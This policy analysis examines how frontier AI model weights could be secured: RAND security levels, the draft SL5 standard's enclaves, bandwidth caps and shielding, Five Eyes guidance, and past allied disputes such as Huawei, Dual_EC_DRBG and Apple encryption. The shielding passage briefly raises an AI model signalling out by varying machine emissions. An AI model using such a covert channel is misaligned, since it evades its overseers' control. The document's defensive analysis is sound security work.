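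RAND's researchers described their lists of measures as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". They wrote that a system at one of the first four levels can "likely" stop its class of attacker, whereas one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most attackers in its class. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Anyone writing requirements for the upper levels has to choose between those views with little public evidence.

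### Where the laboratories stand

Laboratories don't publish the security level they have reached. In her May talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind the draft standard, so she talks to these companies, but she presented this as her own estimate. If she was right, a typical laboratory could keep out a professional hacker making an opportunistic attempt, but perhaps not a determined criminal gang or a dishonest employee. The companies have had a year and a half to improve since then.

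Developers' published security commitments were also modest around that time. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 RAND study, found that Google DeepMind planned only Security Level 2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had committed to no specific security measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo gives two reasons why companies underinvest. A stolen model can harm many people who aren't the developer's customers or shareholders, and a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind competitors that don't. Both reasons support a requirement that applies to every developer at once.

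According to RAND, no one could meet SL5 in 2024, and doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Hardware is part of the problem. As of early 2026, commercial AI chips still lacked some of the protections in the draft standard, and adding features to a chip takes years.

### A draft standard for SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a version 0.1 draft, dated March and published more widely in May. The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The standard is designed to defend against an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

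The people thanked by name include OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA. As with the agencies' 2023 guidelines, companies helped write requirements that they might later have to meet, though they don't seem to have made these requirements easy.

The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. Many of its controls have blanks for an organisation to fill in. One, for example, requires two people to approve certain actions but leaves the organisation to specify which actions. An overlay fills in some of these blanks and adds instructions for a particular use. For this control, Thiergart and colleagues add that one of the two people approving any operation on the weights must be a custodian with the highest level of vetting. A company that already uses the catalogue can quickly see what the draft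 adds.

The draft covers 43 controls in ten families, chosen because they take years to prepare. Ten of the controls mostly point to NIST's existing supply-chain advice. Four ideas underlie many of the other 33.

The first is the "weight enclave". The developer builds a network with no outside connection and, inside it, a smaller, more restricted area for the computers that hold the weights. Only programs that have passed testing and carry a cryptographic signature may run in the enclave, and nobody may write code there. Researchers, and AI models running their own experiments, work in the larger network outside the enclave. Each enclave has to fit in a single building.

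Second, a physical device limits how fast data can leave the enclave. Unlike most security measures, this works even if nobody detects the theft, because the model is too big to get out in a useful time.

Links between sites need two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, which is the NSA's "Rule of Two" for protecting classified information with commercial products. A spy who has found a flaw in one device, or bribed its maker to add one, must still get past the other. Each device must also use an encryption module validated to at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the American government standard. The draft does not settle whether any long-distance link can withstand a top state attacker, even with these protections.

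The buildings follow ICD 705, the American rules for rooms where people read the most sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, normally without windows. People enter one at a time through two interlocking doors and leave phones and other wireless devices outside. At least two people with the highest vetting must be present. The racks that hold the weights need shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Otherwise someone with a receiver nearby might work out what the machines were doing, and an AI model might learn to send messages by varying the machines' emissions.

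An assessor could easily check some of this, such as whether there are two encryption devices from different makers. Other parts are not yet precise enough to count as a standard. The developer decides which of its models need SL5 protection, so a company could comply by listing none. The company's own security chief also certifies the building, and the draft leaves open whether that certification is worth much compared with a government inspection.

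The draft also doesn't fit the way these companies make most of their money, because customers can't reach a model on a network with no outside connections. According to the draft, the first user will probably be a laboratory whose models do its AI research. By then, the model may be worth more to the company for internal use than for sale. Until then, a developer would have to keep its public models at a lower security level.

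### The arithmetic of a bandwidth limit

Thiergart and colleagues give no figure for the limit on outgoing data, because it depends on the size of the model and how long the developer wants to delay a thief. The minimum time needed to send out a full copy is the size of the weights divided by the limit.

A model with two trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up four terabytes. To make stealing it take at least two years, or 63 million seconds, the developer would have to limit transfers to about 63 kilobytes a second, which is slower than almost any home internet connection.

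At roughly four bytes per token of text, 63 kilobytes a second is about 16,000 tokens a second, which is far too little for a public chatbot. Sending a million people 50 tokens a second each would take 200 megabytes a second, and at that rate someone could copy out the entire model in under six hours. A closed laboratory might manage with the lower limit, because 16,000 tokens a second is enough for 320 AI agents writing continuously at 50 tokens a second. If nine-tenths of what they write is reasoning that nobody outside the enclave needs, the developer can delete it before sending the rest out, and so run 3,200 agents. The draft recommends this kind of trimming.

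The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about output limits, which some thought very useful and nearly painless and others thought useless and crippling. How much the limits hamper users seems to depend mainly on whether the enclave serves the public or a few hundred researchers.

The limit also has weaknesses. A thief could round each weight to half a byte, which loses some quality, and finish in six months instead of two years. If the developer keeps copies in four enclaves, the thief could also take a different quarter of the model from each and finish in about six weeks. The developer therefore has to set one limit for all the enclaves together. Ordinary traffic makes the theft harder because it uses most of the channel, so the stolen data has to fit beside it or be hidden inside it.

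This limit also makes it difficult to train a model across several sites, because the computers exchange updates that can be as large as the model itself. Sending a single four-terabyte update would take two years. Thiergart and colleagues tentatively suggest that staff carry encrypted disks between sites once a day. But a four-terabyte disk fits in a pocket, so the limit protects the weights only as well as guards can stop people from taking disks out without permission.

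### What the agencies said in April 2024

*Deploying AI Systems Securely*, the April 2024 guidance led by NSA, appears to come closest to a standard for protecting model weights among the Five Eyes agencies' joint AI documents. The agencies called weights "the essence of the AI system". Under the heading "Protect model weights", they recommended that organisations harden the interfaces for accessing weights, add hardware protections "as feasible", and "aggressively isolate weight storage". Recommendations elsewhere in the document include encrypting the weights and storing the keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device made for that purpose.

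Some of the wording closely resembles RAND's. The agencies wrote that weights "uniquely represent the result of many costly and challenging prerequisites", and RAND has almost the same sentence. The agencies may have drawn on RAND's 2023 interim report, although they didn't list it among their sources. RAND places several of the agencies' recommendations, including isolated storage and protection against radio emissions, at SL4. But the agencies left out the levels, so a reader can't tell which attackers each measure is meant to stop.

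The table compares the guidance with the SL5 draft on the main controls.

| Subject and control number | April 2024 joint guidance | What the SL5 draft adds |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval, AC-3(2) | Access only for privileged users, under two-person control | One of the two must be a fully vetted custodian |
| Approved software, CM-7(5) | Use validated code, and run the model in a sealed-off environment | Only tested and signed programs may run beside the weights |
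| Outside connections, SC-7 | Firewalls that admit approved traffic | No outside connections |
| Leaks through outputs, SC-7(10) | Return as little data as the task needs, and watch for attempts to extract more | A hardware limit on everything that leaves |
| Isolation, SC-7(21) | Store weights in a vault, a separate enclave or a hardware security module | Isolation while the weights are in use as well as in storage |
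| Links between sites, SC-8(1) and SC-29 | The latest version of TLS, the encryption that websites use | Two encryption devices from different makers |
| Encryption keys, SC-28(3) | Keys in a hardware security module | A key store inside each AI chip, which the host computer can't read |
| Radio emissions, PE-19(1) and SA-4 | Protection where feasible | Shielded rooms, and racks that meet a stated figure |
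| Entry to the building, PE-2(3) and PE-3(8) | Nothing | Interlocking doors, and two vetted people present |
| Staff vetting, PS-3 | Nothing on vetting, though it covers training and monitoring | A detailed background form for all staff, with new checks every 13 to 18 months |
| Tampering with chips, SR-9 | Security updates for hardware | Chips that resist physical attack, with safeguards from design onwards |

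The guidance comes closest to a standard for protecting model weights in its coverage of two-person approval, encryption keys and isolated storage. It covers physical and personnel security least, although intelligence agencies know more about these than almost anyone.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the two documents have different readers. The agencies wrote for organisations that run someone else's model on their own machines, and few of those organisations could build a windowless room with shielded racks. But the companies that train frontier models hold the copies most worth stealing, and the agencies haven't written an equivalent document for them.

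### What the agencies could contribute

Public sources reveal little about how states attack. National security experts told RAND that most of the well-resourced state operations they knew of had never become public. A company that planned its defences from published cases would therefore prepare for attacks that failed or were detected. An agency that carries out such operations also knows about attacks that succeeded without being detected.

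Governments can also test a company's defences realistically. Nevo proposes that the NSA, the CIA and the US military's Cyber Command attack important AI systems every three months, using unpublished software flaws, physical break-ins and deception. They would sometimes start with an employee's login, to see what a dishonest insider could do. Commercial testers can't legally or practically do all of this. The results would also show which requirements in a standard made a difference, which can't be determined just by reading the standard.

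Companies also need help with vetting. The draft has them use a private version of the US government's security clearance form, but they can check the answers only against sources they can legally access, and they can't ask an intelligence service whether an applicant has met a foreign spy. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and suggest that government may have to take part. Nevo cites nuclear power as a precedent for special employment rules.

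Governments also certify equipment and build secure sites. NIST validates encryption modules in a joint programme with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, so two of the five countries already share one kind of technical approval. Nevo proposes that American government departments build small secure data centres for running models, followed by full-size ones at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

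Developers can benefit from the agencies' knowledge even if the agencies don't write the standard. The SL5 draft already borrows the NSA's Rule of Two and shielding figures, and the intelligence community's building rules, all from documents that outsiders could obtain. The agencies could add what they haven't published. Slow drafting would also matter less here than for AI agents, because requirements such as wall thickness don't change with each new model.

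### Why their help is awkward

Some of the unpublished details may have to stay unpublished, because a thief could plan around an exact alarm response time or traffic limit. According to Nevo, the United States has held back some technology for protecting hardware against tampering. For two NSA documents on radio emissions, the SL5 draft links to copies on private websites, presumably because official copies were hard to find. One of those websites is a mirror of a site known for publishing leaks.

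One solution is a public standard with a secret annex. The public text might require a limit on outgoing data, and the annex would explain how to set that limit to counter a particular country's methods. But the annex would be subject to originator control, and only people with clearances could read it. American companies could probably get clearances for a few employees. A Canadian start-up would have to get the text through its own government, which would need American consent if the material came from Washington.

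The agencies also break into other people's systems, so the conflict between their two missions arises here too. A newspaper report cited by RAND put the number of American offensive cyber operations in 2011 at 231. Engineers remember cases in which agencies were suspected of weakening encryption, and a developer might wonder whether a product the agencies recommended had a backdoor. Testers who spend a month attacking a laboratory also learn its weaknesses, and an American company may not want even a friendly foreign agency to know them.

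The allies have little to bargain with. A few American companies own most frontier weights, and even London-based Google DeepMind has an American parent. If Australia's cyber agency announced strict rules for weights, most developers could comply by keeping their weights out of Australia. The allies do have land, electricity and customers. Thiergart suggested that governments could offer cheaper power, or exemptions from building regulations, to companies that reach a certain level of security. She was talking about the United States, but an ally with spare electricity could make the same offer.

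A weights standard would also leave other secrets exposed. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines the methods that make models better or cheaper to train. Better methods halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief who learned a year's worth of them could train a similar model with about a third of the computing. Such a secret may be a few lines of code or a remark at a conference, so a bandwidth limit would not contain it. At the top two security levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that companies would have to divide staff into sealed groups and restrict their travel. This would limit researchers' freedom more than locking up a file would, and five countries seem less likely to agree on it.

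### When allies would need a common standard

A common standard for protecting model weights becomes useful when a company's weights or employees cross a border. If an American company keeps its weights in the United States and employs only Americans, an American standard is enough. Allies would still benefit from that standard, but they would have nothing to coordinate.

Suppose an American developer rents a data centre in Britain to serve European customers. The American building rules cover American agencies and their contractors, and Britain has its own rules. Someone has to decide whether the US government will accept a British inspector's approval, or whether American inspectors may enter the site. The British operator's guards and technicians also need vetting under British employment and privacy law. Thiergart and colleagues list equivalent screening for international offices among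 their unanswered questions. The two governments could extend the equivalent-protection rule in the 1961 General Security Agreement to model weights, but the company that owns the weights would have to be a party to the arrangement.

Foreign staff raise a similar problem inside the United States. According to Thiergart's informal account, a very high proportion of technical staff at these companies are not American citizens, and some hold posts that nobody else could fill. She thought American clearances were too slow for the industry. If the Five Eyes countries agreed on one form of vetting for AI work, an Australian engineer could arrive in San Francisco already vetted by her own government, using records that no American company could see. This wouldn't help with the many engineers from outside the Five Eyes.

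The third case is an allied government that wants its own copy of a model, for example to run on a secret military network. The weights would sit in a building that the developer doesn't control. A poorly guarded copy undoes the protection of all the others, and RAND's list of 38 attacks includes "additional (less secure) copies". Before handing over the weights, the developer and the American government would want proof that the ally's defences were as good as the developer's. The April 2024 guidance fits this case best, because the ally would be running a model that another organisation had built.

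Outside testers need something similar on a smaller scale. An AI security institute that examines a model's internal workings needs much deeper access than a customer does. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls for shared names for levels of access, from "black-box" to "white-box", so that developers, testers and governments mean the same thing. It also warns against letting security concerns block safety testing. A tester that can show it meets an agreed standard would be harder to refuse.

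Britain is probably the easiest partner for Washington to start with, because it has both a large signals intelligence agency and an AI security institute. RAND published a proposal for the two countries in June 2026, *Advancing U.S.–UK Cooperation to Secure Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Two governments would negotiate an agreement more quickly than five, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand could join later, as they did with the signals intelligence pact.

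### Who could make it binding

None of this obliges a developer to do anything. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, examined seven American systems for enforcing security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that a system needs a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and penalties. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied. The study then sketches three ways to enforce AI security and a fourth that relies on cooperation alone.

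| Approach | What would make developers comply | Level of security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Congress creates a regulator that can inspect, fine and suspend a developer | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | A developer that fails can't sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A company that fails an audit loses its certificate, publicly | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
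| Voluntary cooperation | Nothing except commercial interest | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, and nobody has tried any of the four systems as described, but the reasoning behind the ratings is sound. A voluntary scheme can't require much, because a company that finds the rules too expensive can leave. Only the law in the first row would cover every high-risk developer, and Mitch and colleagues consider it the best able to deal with attacks by states. It would also be the most expensive for industry and, since Congress would have to pass it, probably the slowest to take effect. The researchers recommend choosing according to how dangerous frontier AI seems, so the law is the better choice for anyone who expects catastrophic harm, though certification might be enough for others.

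All four designs are American. The Five Eyes cyber agencies could help write requirements and test whether companies meet them, which are two of the four things a system needs. They couldn't run the system or impose penalties on developers. An American regulator could perhaps regulate an American company's weights abroad by making the company responsible for every copy, but it would still need the host country's permission to inspect the building where the weights are kept.

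Allies could copy the purchasing approach without waiting for Congress. If the five defence ministries required the same assessment and accepted one another's results, a developer could pass once and sell to all of them. That would be worth more to the developer than any single allied contract, and one assessment would be cheaper than five. The ministries would first have to agree on a security level. If the estimates are right, no current supplier would qualify at SL5, while SL2 would admit companies whose model weights an organised criminal gang could steal. A more realistic start would be to require SL3 for ordinary contracts and set a date for moving to SL4.

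The most practical first step is a rule for the copies of frontier weights that the five governments hold themselves. Each government can already tell its departments how to protect sensitive systems, so it could require two-person control, a limit on outgoing data and an inspected building for these copies without a new law or a developer's consent. The cyber agencies could write the rule together, starting from the April 2024 guidance and adding figures from the SL5 draft. The rule would apply to very few machines, and the security of the originals in the developers' data centres would still depend on the developers or Washington.

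## Where has allied coordination on technology security failed before?

Even a common rule for the governments' own copies of model weights would require the five countries to agree on the risk and trust whoever drafted it. American allies have a mixed record on both. Between 2018 and 2022, Australia, Britain and Canada reached different decisions about the same Chinese telecoms supplier. In 2018, delegates to an international standards body rejected two ciphers, largely because the NSA had designed them. In 2025, Britain and the United States quarrelled over encryption, and several governments withheld intelligence from their partners.

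### Huawei and 5G

A mobile network has a core, which routes traffic and holds customers' details, and an edge, made up of the masts and antennas that connect to phones. Security agencies had traditionally kept suppliers they distrusted out of the core and let them sell equipment for the edge. When operators began planning fifth-generation (5G) networks, the agencies worried that the Chinese government could order Huawei, a large Chinese supplier, to spy on customers or disrupt a network.

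| Country | Date | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 23 August 2018 | No 5G equipment from suppliers likely to be under a foreign government's direction, including Huawei and its Chinese rival ZTE |
| United Kingdom | 28 January 2020 | Huawei excluded from the core and limited to 35% of the edge |
| United Kingdom | 14 July 2020 | No new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020, and none left in 5G networks by the end of 2027 |
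| Canada | 19 May 2022 | Plan to ban Huawei and ZTE, with removal from 5G by 2024 and from 4G by the end of 2027 |

Part of the gap between Australia and the UK came from different technical judgements about the same technology. The Australian government concluded that no combination of security controls could sufficiently reduce the risk (AOL, *Australia bans Huawei from 5G network over security concerns*, 2018). Burgess, the head of the Australian Signals Directorate, explained that the old separation of core and edge no longer worked in 5G, so a threat anywhere in the network could endanger all of it (*Director-General ASD speech to ASPI National Security Dinner*, 2018). Ian Levy, NCSC-UK's technical director, agreed that the line had blurred but thought his agency could still identify the sensitive functions and keep risky suppliers away from them (Technology Decisions, *Huawei cleared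 to provide equipment for UK 5G*).

Timing explains more of this disagreement than reliance on older Huawei equipment, which both countries had. Huawei had supplied British fixed networks since 2005 and, by its own account, Australian mobile networks for close to 15 years. Australia announced its ban on the eve of an auction of 5G frequencies, although Vodafone Australia still complained about the effect on investment plans, according to RCR Wireless News' *Australia bans Huawei, ZTE from providing 5G gear to local carriers*. By 2020, British operators were already using Huawei 5G equipment. BT and Vodafone said they would need at least five years to remove the company's equipment, according to ITPro's *UK gov bans Huawei from 5G network in major U-turn*.

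Cost mattered too, but it can't have been decisive. Oliver Dowden, the British minister responsible, told Parliament that the restrictions on Huawei could delay 5G by two to three years and add as much as £2 billion in costs, The Canary reported. The government accepted the delay and expense in July 2020, less than six months after it had allowed Huawei into the 5G network.

On 15 May 2020, the United States barred suppliers anywhere in the world from using American technology to make Huawei-designed chips without a licence. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) assessed how Huawei could respond. Huawei could put general-purpose processors into products designed for its own chips, which the NCSC didn't trust it to do securely, or it could make chips without American tools, which the NCSC expected to take decades. The sanctions also threatened Britain's inspections of Huawei products.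 Since 2010, a centre in Banbury had carried out these inspections under the agency's direction, but the centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which was on an American sanctions list. Huawei could therefore no longer send it the affected equipment or designs.

The agency treated mobile and fibre networks differently. It advised mobile operators not to use the redesigned equipment because they had two other large suppliers, Ericsson and Nokia. Fibre broadband operators had only Nokia, and the agency considered dependence on one company more dangerous than using Huawei. It let them keep buying Huawei equipment for a transitional period, which the UK government expected to last no more than two years (*Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*). The agency also rejected the immediate removal of all Huawei equipment, because replacing so much of the national network at once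 would have been "perilous".

Canada took longer still, finishing its review after more than three years, two elections and a prisoner exchange, according to *The Logic*. China had detained two Canadians after Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief on an American warrant. Parsons suggests in *The Policy and Political Implications of 'Securing Canada's Telecommunications Systems'* that Canada, like Britain, may have acted mainly because of American export restrictions. The ban also lacked a clear legal basis. In February 2025, the Government of Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* still said that future legislation would provide the necessary powers.

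AI security standards could easily follow the same pattern. Five agencies might sign a joint warning about poorly protected models, but their governments might then set different limits because some have fewer alternatives. A country with no frontier developer of its own would hesitate to bar a foreign one that failed an assessment. If the governments did eventually agree, it might be because of an American rule about chips or models, as with Huawei, rather than joint analysis.

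The comparison with Huawei is weak in two respects. Replacing thousands of masts takes years, whereas a customer can often switch to another company's model in weeks. Governments also wanted to keep Huawei out as a foreign supplier, whereas a standard for model weights would mostly protect the products of an ally's companies.

### Distrust of the NSA's designs

Encryption relies on keys that nobody can guess, which computers create with random-number generators. The NSA designed one such generator, Dual_EC_DRBG. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted it in November 2005, according to a conference talk by the cryptographers Ashur and Luykx. NIST followed in 2006.

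The generator uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q, and a secret internal number, *s*. At each step, it multiplies both points by *s*. It takes the next internal number from *s*P and the output from *s*Q, removing 16 bits from the output. Working backwards from *s*Q to *s* is practically impossible, so the output looks safe.

But if whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which P = *d*Q, they can take one output, try the 65,536 possible values of the missing bits, and recover *s*Q. Multiplying by *d* gives *d*(*s*Q) = *s*P, which yields the next internal number. From then on, they can predict the generator's output, including any keys made from it. Nobody else can do this, or tell from the two points whether anyone knows *d*.

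In 2007, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier publicly raised the possibility that the Dual_EC_DRBG random number generator had a back door (Silicon UK, *NIST Stops Recommending Controversial Random Number Generator*). NIST kept the generator in its guidance. In September 2013, after the Snowden leaks, the New York Times reported that the NSA had put in a back door during development (GCN, 2013). NIST advised people to stop using the generator that month. It removed the generator from a draft of the guidance in April 2014 and from the final version in June 2015, citing its own evaluation and "the lack of public confidence in the algorithm".

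Two other NSA designs suffered as a result. The agency published Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers for small, cheap devices, in 2013. It proposed them for an ISO standard two years later, according to *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of the Simon and Speck*, by Ashur and Luykx. The American delegation included a handful of NSA officials. Reuters spoke to a dozen current and former delegates for *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight*, and some of them had told one another by email that they distrusted the Americans' motives. The sceptics included experts from Germany, Japan and Israel, according to SC Magazine. ISO rejected both families in April 2018.

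Tech Monitor also reports claims that the NSA refused to answer questions about some matrices in Simon's key schedule, which turns one key into a series of smaller ones. Dual_EC_DRBG had already shown that unexplained numbers could hide a back door, so any refusal to explain these gave delegates a further reason for distrust. Schneier (2018), in *Two NSA Algorithms Rejected by the ISO*, doubted that either family had a back door. If he was right, the delegates rejected sound ciphers, but they had no easy way of knowing that.

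Germany, Japan and Israel later signed the 2023 guidelines on secure AI development, as did the NSA. This is consistent with their earlier position, because anyone can read a recommendation to isolate stored weights and decide whether it makes sense, whereas an expert can study a cipher for years and miss a deliberate flaw. Distrust is therefore most likely to affect the parts of an AI standard that outsiders can't examine, such as a required encryption device, a monitoring program or a classified annex. The agencies could reduce this distrust by explaining each design choice and letting a civilian body publish the standard, though NIST's experience suggests that a civilian publisher alone isn't enough.

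The delegates also gave up little by saying no, because ISO had already approved two other ciphers for small devices. AI developers have fewer other ways to learn what signals intelligence agencies know about how states steal secrets, so they may accept the agencies' advice even if they don't entirely trust them.

### Encryption between friends

On 3 December 2024, in response to the Salt Typhoon intrusions, American, Australian, Canadian and New Zealand agencies published CISA's *Enhanced Visibility and Hardening Guidance for Communications Infrastructure* (2024). Britain did not sign the guidance but, according to Robinson+Cole's *Public Urged to Encrypt Mobile Phone Messaging and Calls*, issued a supportive statement.

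It is not publicly known why Britain did not sign the guidance. Encryption is one possible reason, because the British government wanted companies to keep encrypted data within reach of investigators, and its dispute with Apple became public about two months later. However, there is no public evidence that this was the reason. Britain may also have seen little need for the advice because it already had strict security rules for telecoms companies. Security Magazine's *CISA’s communications guidance* reports that a White House official said the United States would follow the British and Australian example. But Australia signed despite having such rules, so this explanation is not fully convincing either. The episode therefore offers little basis for predictions about AI, except that other missing signatures will be just as hard to interpret.

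The Apple dispute is much better documented. Apple's Advanced Data Protection creates encryption keys on customers' own devices, so Apple can't read what they store in iCloud, even when it receives a lawful request. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the British home secretary give a company a "technical capability notice", a secret order to maintain the ability to provide data. Apple received one and withdrew the feature from British users in February 2025 (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, expressed "grave concern" and ordered a legal review. President Trump compared the demand to "something that you hear about with China".

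Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the judges of the tribunal hearing Apple's challenge, set out what followed. In July 2025, a British official told the Financial Times that the dispute was annoying the American vice-president and that the Home Office would have to back down. On 19 August, Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a "back door" to Americans' data. Bloomberg's *UK Drops Demand for Apple Encryption ‘Backdoor’ on Americans* (2025) reports that the two governments were trying to complete a trade deal at the time. On 1 October, the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new order in September and that Washington was no longer pressing for its withdrawal.

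Apple's first legal claim ended because circumstances had changed, and the company began a second in July 2026. On 19 November, over the government's objections, the tribunal publicly confirmed that Britain had given Apple a notice. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice was lawful and plans to hear that question in the first half of 2027. The government says the notice only requires Apple to keep helping police and intelligence agencies as it has for years.

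The secrecy of Britain's order also limited what Apple, an American company, could tell its own legislature. Senator Ron Wyden and Congressman Warren Davidson wrote to the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the US attorney general and vice-president but had forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress.

The same thing could happen to an AI developer. Suppose the five countries adopted a standard under which a developer's staff could not read customers' conversations with its models. One of the five could then secretly order the developer to keep a way of reading them. The developer would have to break either the order or the standard, and if it broke the standard, an assessor from another country might never learn why. The US government might object on behalf of Americans, as it did in 2025, but its apparent loss of interest that autumn suggests it would do less for other countries'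 users.

The analogy fits model weights poorly. Detectives investigating a fraud may want the suspect's conversations with a chatbot, but they would learn nothing about him from the model's weights. A government could therefore demand strict protection for weights without making its police investigations harder.

### Intelligence withheld in 2025

In early March 2025, the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine. CIA director John Ratcliffe said on 5 March that Trump had ordered the pause because he doubted President Zelensky's commitment to peace. Ukraine had used American warnings to move equipment, activate air defences and sound sirens before Russian attacks, according to Just Security. Overt Defense's *CIA Director* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that Washington also formally blocked allies from passing its intelligence to Ukraine. Originator control, which exists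 to protect sources, had become a way to stop Ukraine from getting the same information elsewhere. But the United States reportedly kept sharing intelligence on the war with its closest allies, according to UNITED24 Media.

The US pause in intelligence sharing with Ukraine ended on 11 March 2025, after Ukraine said it was open to a 30-day ceasefire. An analysis from Carleton University treats the episode as evidence that intelligence support can serve as leverage. Nineteen months later, Euronews discussed the possibility of another pause in *Could the US cut Ukraine off from vital military intelligence again?* (2026).

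Later that year, two allies limited their intelligence sharing with the United States. *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns* (Bertrand, 2025) reported on 11 November, citing unnamed sources, that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence about suspected drug-trafficking boats in the Caribbean because it believed American strikes on them were illegal. The British prime minister's office did not deny this, according to Daily Sabah's *UK halts sharing some intel with US over deadly Caribbean strikes*. Canada set a narrower limit. It planned to keep working with the US Coast Guard but told Washington not to use Canadian intelligence to choose targets for the strikes, according to Just Security's *Early Edition* (2025).

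DutchNews' *Security services still sharing data with US despite concerns* (2025) reported that, in April 2025, the Dutch services had not reduced their cooperation with the United States, which one source called essential in some matters. But in October, the heads of the civilian service, AIVD, and the military service, MIVD, said they were sharing less. In a letter to Gabbard, two members of Congress, Himes and Castro (2025), quoted the MIVD head, who had said "Sometimes we don't share things anymore", and the AIVD head, who had warned about the politicisation of Dutch intelligence and violations of human rights. In its annual report for 2025, AIVD (2026) described its closer work with other European services as a turning point.

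These governments had different reasons. Washington wanted to pressure Ukraine. Britain and Canada wanted to avoid helping with strikes they objected to, which is close to the partnership's rule that no member may ask another to do something unlawful. The Dutch worried about how the Trump administration would use their information.

In each case, an unrelated dispute interrupted intelligence sharing, and the same could happen to warnings about AI. For example, a British developer might stop receiving American alerts about foreign hackers because of a trade dispute between the two governments. Any AI standard that relied on up-to-date secret information, such as a classified list of current attack methods, would be vulnerable to this. A published standard would be safer because countries that had the text could keep using it even if intelligence sharing stopped.

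Ukraine, however, is not a member of the Five Eyes, so the UKUSA presumption of sharing did not apply to it. The British limit covered only one operation. If the United States withheld intelligence about threats to AI, it could also hurt itself, because American companies would own many of the models at risk in an allied data centre.

### Did ordinary cooperation carry on?

Most routine technical work seems to have survived these disputes. On 27 August 2025, eight days after Gabbard's announcement about Apple, agencies from the United States, Britain and 11 other countries, including the Netherlands, published the detailed advisory on Chinese hackers. British, Canadian and Dutch agencies signed the American-led guidance on AI in industrial systems in December, a month after the report about the Caribbean. When journalists asked the Home Office about Apple in August, it cited Britain's long-standing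 security and intelligence arrangements with the United States, according to SiliconANGLE's *US spy chief says UK has dropped backdoor order for Apple* (2025). The Dutch intelligence chiefs stressed that relations remained excellent and that they decided case by case what to share, Odessa Journal reported.

Joint publications are imperfect evidence of cooperation because they don't show whether partners are sharing less raw intelligence. The Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) describes a trend towards greater independence among America's partners, who could gradually withdraw for years while still signing every joint publication.

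The agencies' good relations are still a reason to expect more joint advice on AI, but a weaker reason to expect a binding standard, because advice requires very little of its signatories. In the Huawei case, the Australian and British agencies could exchange analysis freely, but their governments had to decide which supplier to exclude and how much delay and expense to accept. A standard that a frontier developer could fail would force governments to make similar decisions.

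## What did the June 2026 cut-off of Anthropic's models show?

In June 2026, the US government issued an export order without its allies, which led Anthropic to switch off two of its most capable models for all customers worldwide. Foreign users did not regain access to either model until July. The order was binding but was not based on a published standard, and there is no public evidence that the US warned the other Five Eyes governments first.

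### A voluntary scheme, ten days earlier

On 2 June, President Trump had issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave officials 60 days to design a scheme for early government access to advanced models. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Participating developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier version reportedly allowed 90 days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

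The order doesn't mention allies or define "trusted partner". GCHQ or a Canadian power company could become one if American officials and the developer agreed, but neither has a right to be considered. Because the test is secret, an allied government can't work out which models the scheme will cover unless the NSA tells it.

Trump specified that this part of the order did not authorise a compulsory licence for new models. That provision did not limit what officials could do under other laws.

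### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and used smaller AI systems called classifiers to block requests that looked like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that find and fix security flaws. Glasswing had grown to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

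Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* reports, citing an official, that the administration had tried to persuade Anthropic to hold the models back. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The rule covered foreign governments and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

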